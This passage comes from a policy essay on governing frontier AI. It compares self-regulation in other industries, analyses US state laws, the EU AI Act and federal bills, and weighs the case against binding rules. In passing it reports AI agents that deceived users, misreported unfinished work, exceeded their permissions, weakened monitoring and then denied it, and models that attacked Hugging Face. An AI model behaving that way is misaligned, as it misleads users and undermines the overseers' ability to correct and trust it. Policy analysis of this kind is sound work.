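| Shared reputation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Inspection | None during the moratorium | National safety reviews | Self-assessment at first, later outside audits | Every two years, by peers | New and uneven |
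| Sanctions | Loss of funding, from 1976 | Governments could refuse approval | Expulsion, unused by 2000 | Peer pressure and insurance | Almost none |
| Regulator in reserve | NIH | National authorities | Yes, but it did not enforce the codes | NRC | Unpredictable |

Frontier AI most resembles these other fields in having few actors. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) counted only a handful of companies at the frontier, and five frontier labs signed the White House accord in 2026. But Chinese labs are outside any American arrangement, and a new lab, unlike a new nuclear plant, doesn't need a licence.

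Having a small number of developers also helps because of the "unilateralist's curse", which Trout (2025) applies to AI in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. The more developers decide independently whether something is safe, the more likely it is that one of them makes a disastrous mistake, even if all of them mean well. If each lab has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, the chance that at least one does so is 14% with three labs and 26% with six.

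Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, also thinks that the labs share a reputation, as nuclear utilities did after Three Mile Island, so one careless lab could turn the public and governments against all of them. But so far customers have not punished even OpenAI for the attack on Hugging Face, and they soon wanted more of GPT-6 Astra than the company could supply. It may therefore take a much worse accident before the labs feel that one lab's mistakes threaten them all. Drawing on the chemical industry, King and Lenox warn that an association set up to protect a reputation can try to change public opinion instead of fixing the underlying problem.

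Inspection of AI labs has only just begun, with embedded evaluators that Anthropic chose itself. The labs have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Trout says has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO. If the labs copied INPO's method, OpenAI's engineers would spend weeks inside Anthropic and learn methods that could be worth billions to a competitor. The oil spill commission expected oil companies to face the same difficulty and to worry about antitrust law.

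Sanctions are the weakest point. No association can expel a lab from the market, and labs have revised their written promises without any penalty beyond criticism. Labs also have no funder like the NIH, which could cut off funds without losing money itself. Their money comes from customers and investors, many of whom benefit when new models arrive sooner.

The US government's order on Fable 5 showed that it can act, but it has not threatened action against labs that break their own safety promises. Labs need no licence to train a model, so no agency can revoke one as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can. A regulator also offers little protection if it leaves the work to companies. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it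 "fundamentally flawed".

### Money and speed

The biologists gave up much less by pausing than an AI lab would. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) noted that the new techniques had no practical application yet. A biologist who waited might lose a discovery to a rival, but not billions of dollars in sales. Most of the H5N1 researchers also worked at universities and public institutes and had no product to sell.

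Nuclear utilities had a lot of money at stake but less reason to cut corners to beat one another. King and Lenox note that government regulation reduced competition in the industry. A utility could lend its best engineers to a struggling plant without helping a rival take its customers. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with each other without such regulation.

AI also develops too quickly for INPO's inspection schedule. An INPO inspection takes five to six weeks from preparation to final review, about half of the 75 days between OpenAI's releases of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Inspectors who came every two years would miss several generations of models. Evaluators who stay inside a lab could keep up better, but they would also need time to earn authority. INPO had existed for more than eight years before Peach Bottom's managers lost their jobs and the rest of the industry saw how much influence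 it had.

Nuclear plants use a few established designs, so their inspectors also know fairly well what to look for, but each new frontier model may have abilities and faults that earlier ones lacked. The biologists could relax their rules as they learned that the bacteria were safer than they had feared. AI labs may learn that their next models are more dangerous than they had feared, and would then have to wait longer just as those models became more valuable.

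## What can binding rules do that restraint cannot?

A law applies even to a lab that doesn't want to wait. Amodei gave this as his main reason for wanting one. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes his warning that even if most companies behave safely, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. But few of the AI laws passed so far can make a developer wait. Most only require companies to publish their plans, report incidents or submit to an audit.

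### Can any current law hold back a model?

| Law | In force | Main duties | Can an authority hold back a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 1, 2026 | Follow a published safety framework; report on new models and serious incidents | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Similar, with faster incident reports | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028 | Similar, plus a yearly outside audit | No |
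| EU AI Act | Commission's powers since August 2, 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks; supply documents | Yes, on the EU market |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts its heaviest duties on developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such a company must publish and follow a safety framework. When it releases a frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, but it can do so on the day of the release. It must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but no official has to approve a release.

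California's legislature first passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 much narrower and "very light-touch". New York's legislature included a similar ban in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in 2025, but the version that takes effect in January omits the ban and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident.

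Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to assess their compliance. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the auditor must have access to all the necessary materials, and that no other American AI law requires such an audit. But neither the audits nor the duty to have a safety framework begins until January 1, 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). An auditor may find that a company broke its own rules, but perhaps only months after the model went on sale.

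The EU's law goes further. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission, the EU's executive, may request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $40 billion, close to OpenAI's annualized revenue in May, 3% is $1.2 billion.

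The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate the model and open a dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models, the Commission can make that offer binding. According to the European Commission, these rules cover any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. But a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before a launch, and a recall in Europe would not stop the developer from selling the model elsewhere or using it at its American offices.

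The US government's June 2026 order on Fable 5 also took a model offline. But Congress has passed no law defining when a model is too dangerous to release, so developers can't know in advance what would trigger another such order.

### What if OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra?

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more likely than its predecessor to deceive users about its work and to exceed its permissions. Suppose that the company had launched it in October 2026 as planned, and that it was large enough for all four laws to cover it.

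In California, OpenAI would have had to publish its report by launch day. But SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. An agent that repairs half a program and says it has finished falls far short of that definition.

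OpenAI would also have had to follow its own framework, but the framework did not cover honesty towards users and would probably have allowed the release. The company would still have needed adequate safeguards against hacking.

On October 20, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had weakened the company's monitoring and falsely denied it. If the agent had then damaged a customer's database, OpenAI probably wouldn't have had to report the damage under SB 53, because most kinds of critical incident under that law involve death, injury or a catastrophe. One other kind is a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The case OpenAI disclosed is closer to that, but it isn't clear that the risk of a catastrophe had materially increased.

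New York and Illinois could not have acted under their laws in October, since neither law was in force. For a launch in January 2027, New York would have required similar disclosures, but Illinois would not have required an audit until 2028.

The European Commission could have asked OpenAI for its test results, evaluated the model and requested its withdrawal. It could have demanded that OpenAI reduce the risk only if an evaluation had raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". The Commission might have argued that an agent poses such a risk if it has access to millions of people's files, oversteps its permissions and misreports what it did. OpenAI could have answered that these were ordinary product faults, and the two would probably have argued about it while the model was on sale.

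So none of the four laws would have reliably stopped the launch, and only the EU's could have forced a withdrawal afterwards. OpenAI held itself to a stricter standard than any of them required.

### Amodei's five principles

In his November essay, Amodei outlined five principles for a federal law, which would reach much further than the state laws:

1. Developers assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
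2. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, test frontier models for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. The government can block a model's release, and its training or internal use as well.
3. Every frontier lab admits embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit, such as the waiting period of 60 to 90 days, prevents full recursive self-improvement.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

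Johnson reports that Amodei sees two ways to apply the fifth principle. The government could limit the computing power labs use for AI research, or block the training and deployment of models whose safeguards have not kept up. He prefers the second because it gives labs a reason to build better safeguards. A limit on computing power would be easier to check but would slow careful and careless labs equally. Amodei suggested that a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could decide when a pause is warranted.

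A regulator's power over training and internal use is the biggest difference from existing law. OpenAI was still testing the two models that attacked Hugging Face, and one was unreleased, so a regulator able to block only commercial releases could not have kept both off the internet. The same power might have applied to GPT-6.1 Astra if the testers had counted its tendency to exceed its permissions as an early form of loss of control.

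Five months earlier, in June, Amodei had asked for less. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aeroplanes and proposed a system like the Federal Aviation Administration's, with mandatory testing and a government power to block deployment. He wrote that stronger measures might become necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

The principles are still an outline. A statute would have to define "significantly greater capabilities" and limit how far safeguards may lag, and the labs don't yet agree on how to measure either.

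### Bills in Congress

Several federal proposals came out in 2026, and they differ most on whether anyone could block a model. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

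On July 23 Obernolte introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act. It would mainly require safety reports, risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). None of these would delay a launch by itself. After the attack on Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, wanted the bill to also include rules on containing models during tests (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

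Other members of Congress wanted the government to have the power to stop models. A House bill unveiled the same day as the FRONTIER Act would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating with Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in mid-September that companies could challenge such a decision in court. The senators had not yet published a text or settled how much power the government would have.

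Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. Under it, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the court would owe no deference to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm that might come from blocking the model, but not the harm from leaving it on sale. Evaluators could also certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

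Hashim also found that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, such as its provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. But Anthropic wanted the government to be able to stop dangerous models, and its draft would make stopping them slow and difficult. Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Amodei's November principles are much stronger, and it is unclear whether the next draft will match them.

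#### Should federal law override state law?

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law. Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would displace SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Anthropic's draft would also have kept state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Critics of the draft argued that this could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now.

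Supporters of pre-emption say that companies can't follow a patchwork of 50 laws. Levi and colleagues also describe a growing patchwork. But Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three frontier laws substantially harmonised, and thinks they already amount to a national standard in practice. The patchwork argument will get stronger if states start setting conflicting safety standards.

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei wrote that a federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees, and would allow at most a very narrow override of state frontier laws. An override would matter most if the federal law were weak. If Congress required only reports and audits and overrode the states, no state could later add a power to block models.

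#### The new Congress

By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats, said AI would be one of their top priorities.

President Trump has refused to slow AI and has dismissed calls to regulate it. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto anything Congress passed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. Shobita Parthasarathy, who studies public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may cooperate because they have "seen the consequences of their inaction". Two senior Republicans took part in the Senate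 talks, which suggests she may be right. Trump would probably find it harder to veto a bill they had helped to write.

### The case against binding rules

#### Rules age quickly

SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer, so the duty to report on each new frontier model may not have applied to them, though Anthropic publishes system cards anyway.

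The same threshold may soon cover too many models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed it by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, many of which will probably be far behind the best. A Lawfare article criticizes many state and federal bills on similar grounds, because their definitions of AI may not fit future models.

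Congress can reduce this problem by writing the aims into the law and letting an agency update the numbers. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing group, criticised Anthropic's draft because it did not do this. SB 53 instead holds each company to its own framework, which the company must review every year. That keeps the rules current, but the company can also weaken them if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

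#### Regulators know too little

Amodei argued in June that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs, so their rules can be both burdensome and ineffective. In 2023 and 2024 he had thought that early laws would probably impose pointless duties and miss the real dangers. Even the labs can't reliably measure alignment, and an agency with fewer experts would find it harder. If Anthropic's objections to the order against Fable 5 were right, the order was a mistake of this kind.

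The labs know more about their models than any agency does, but they also have billions of dollars at stake in whether those models are judged safe. Regulators' lack of knowledge is a good reason to give them better access, through licensed testers and embedded evaluators. Klobuchar wants any Senate deal to make developers work with government experts to test their models.

The objection is also stronger against some rules than others. Deciding whether a model is aligned well enough takes expertise that hardly anyone has. A regulator enforcing a 60-day waiting period instead needs to know which models the rule covers, when their training ended and what the lab has used them for since. Embedded evaluators could check most of that.

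#### Large companies gain

Every rule has fixed costs, which large companies can bear more easily. If audits, evaluators and paperwork cost $25 million a year, a lab with $500 million in revenue would spend 5% of its revenue on them, while Anthropic, with annualized revenue of $47 billion in May, would spend about 0.05%. Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping the rules to suit itself.

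Most of these laws try to avoid this by exempting small developers from the heaviest duties. A waiting period would even work against the leading labs, since it would restrict their most capable models and give others time to catch up, so a company that wanted only to protect its lead would be unlikely to propose one. Anthropic's leaked draft is better evidence for the critics, because self-certified evaluators and a weak power to block models would have suited Anthropic well.

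#### Delay withholds benefits

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Suppose AI will one day save 100,000 lives a year. If a six-week delay in AI pushed those benefits back by six weeks, about 11,500 more people would die. Nobody could name these people, so a regulator who feared blame for an accident might give their deaths too little weight.

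A disaster could destroy the same benefits. If it destroyed 50 years of them, a six-week delay would have to reduce the chance of disaster by more than about 0.23 percentage points to prevent more deaths than it caused, not counting anyone the disaster itself killed. Nobody knows whether a given delay would reduce the risk by that much, so this is a stronger reason to block models with specific problems than to slow everything.

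A delay in AI also need not delay treatments by as much. Existing models stay available, and a new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory process, Amodei wrote in June. Faster approval could save far more time than a waiting period would lose. He worries more about slow regulation of AI's products than about regulation of AI itself.

#### The United States could lose its lead

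Trump argues against slowing down because of the American lead over China. Amodei puts that lead at six to twelve months, and repeated waits could use up much of it. If each new model would have doubled the speed of research, American labs would lose roughly six to nine months of progress over six waits of 60 to 90 days. A single blocked release would threaten the lead much less than a permanent limit on the pace of development.

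Amodei replies that the United States should slow China too. Besides export controls on chips, he wants a ban on Chinese use of American data centres and better protection against theft and copying. A careful legislator might also let the agency shorten the waiting period if China came close to catching up, though labs would then have a reason to exaggerate how close it was.

#### Governments can abuse the power

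An administration could punish a company by blocking its model while approving a similar one from a company it favors. Hashim reads Anthropic's leaked draft as the work of a company the executive branch had already targeted. In June, Amodei wanted to limit the power to block models to four risks (hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research), and in November he asked for a well-defined administrative process.

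Court appeals would help, but they take time. A company can lose months over a bad decision if its model has to stay off the market during the appeal, but a dangerous model that stays on sale can cause harm before the judge rules. Congress could let the government block a model immediately, but only for a few weeks unless a court extended the order.

### What liability adds

Liability means that a company may have to pay for harm it causes. Under ordinary negligence rules, the victim must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Unlike most of these laws, liability covers faults that legislators did not think to list. If GPT-6.1 Astra had altered a customer's database without permission, the customer might have been able to sue OpenAI, unless their contract ruled it out, even though no catastrophe had occurred.

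A lab that expects to pay damages has more reason to wait, as in the two-lab game. But courts usually act only after the harm is done, and the damages may exceed what the lab can pay. The botnet that Amodei fears could do more damage than Anthropic could cover, even with its roughly $203 billion in cash and short-term investments. Victims of AI-assisted crime may also struggle to prove which model the criminal used.

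Amodei wants liability in addition to regulation and does not think either is enough alone. He wrote that following AI legislation should not protect a company from lawsuits. If it did, companies would have no financial reason to do more than the law requires. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but not enough alone.

Disclosure laws make lawsuits easier to win. A published test result can prove that a company knew about a fault, and rivals' safety frameworks can help a court decide what reasonable care looks like. But companies may test less or write vaguer reports to avoid creating evidence against themselves. Mandatory outside testing would make that harder.

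The Senate negotiators' bill would add a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. If the government could enforce that duty before anyone was hurt, it would fill part of the gap that lawsuits leave.

### How law and restraint can support each other

SB 53 grew out of voluntary practice. The legislature found that the major developers had already made published safety frameworks an industry standard, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. It then required large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period and embedded evaluators could likewise lead to law by showing legislators what burdens such rules impose and where they fail.

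The duty to comply also gives some voluntary promises legal force. If a lab's framework under SB 53 says it will not release a model above a certain threshold without particular safeguards, releasing one without them could break the law. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. A lab that blamed a delay on an invented catastrophic risk when it was short of chips might break that rule.

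Enforcement will depend on which promises the law covers and how clearly companies write them. SB 53 was already in force during the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI admitted that its framework's wording was ambiguous. If SB 53 covers only OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework, the company could break a promise in its Preparedness Framework without breaking the law. Companies may also promise less if their promises are legally binding, so legislators would need to set some minimum standards themselves.

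A minimum standard also reduces the competitive disadvantage of doing more than the law requires. Suppose a lab wants to keep a new model out of its research for 90 days. If its rivals don't wait, they gain a 90-day advantage, but a law that makes everyone wait 60 days would cut that to 30. The law would also apply to rivals that the lab could not persuade to wait. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who saw no chance of a slowdown, partly because "Elon Musk would never slow down".
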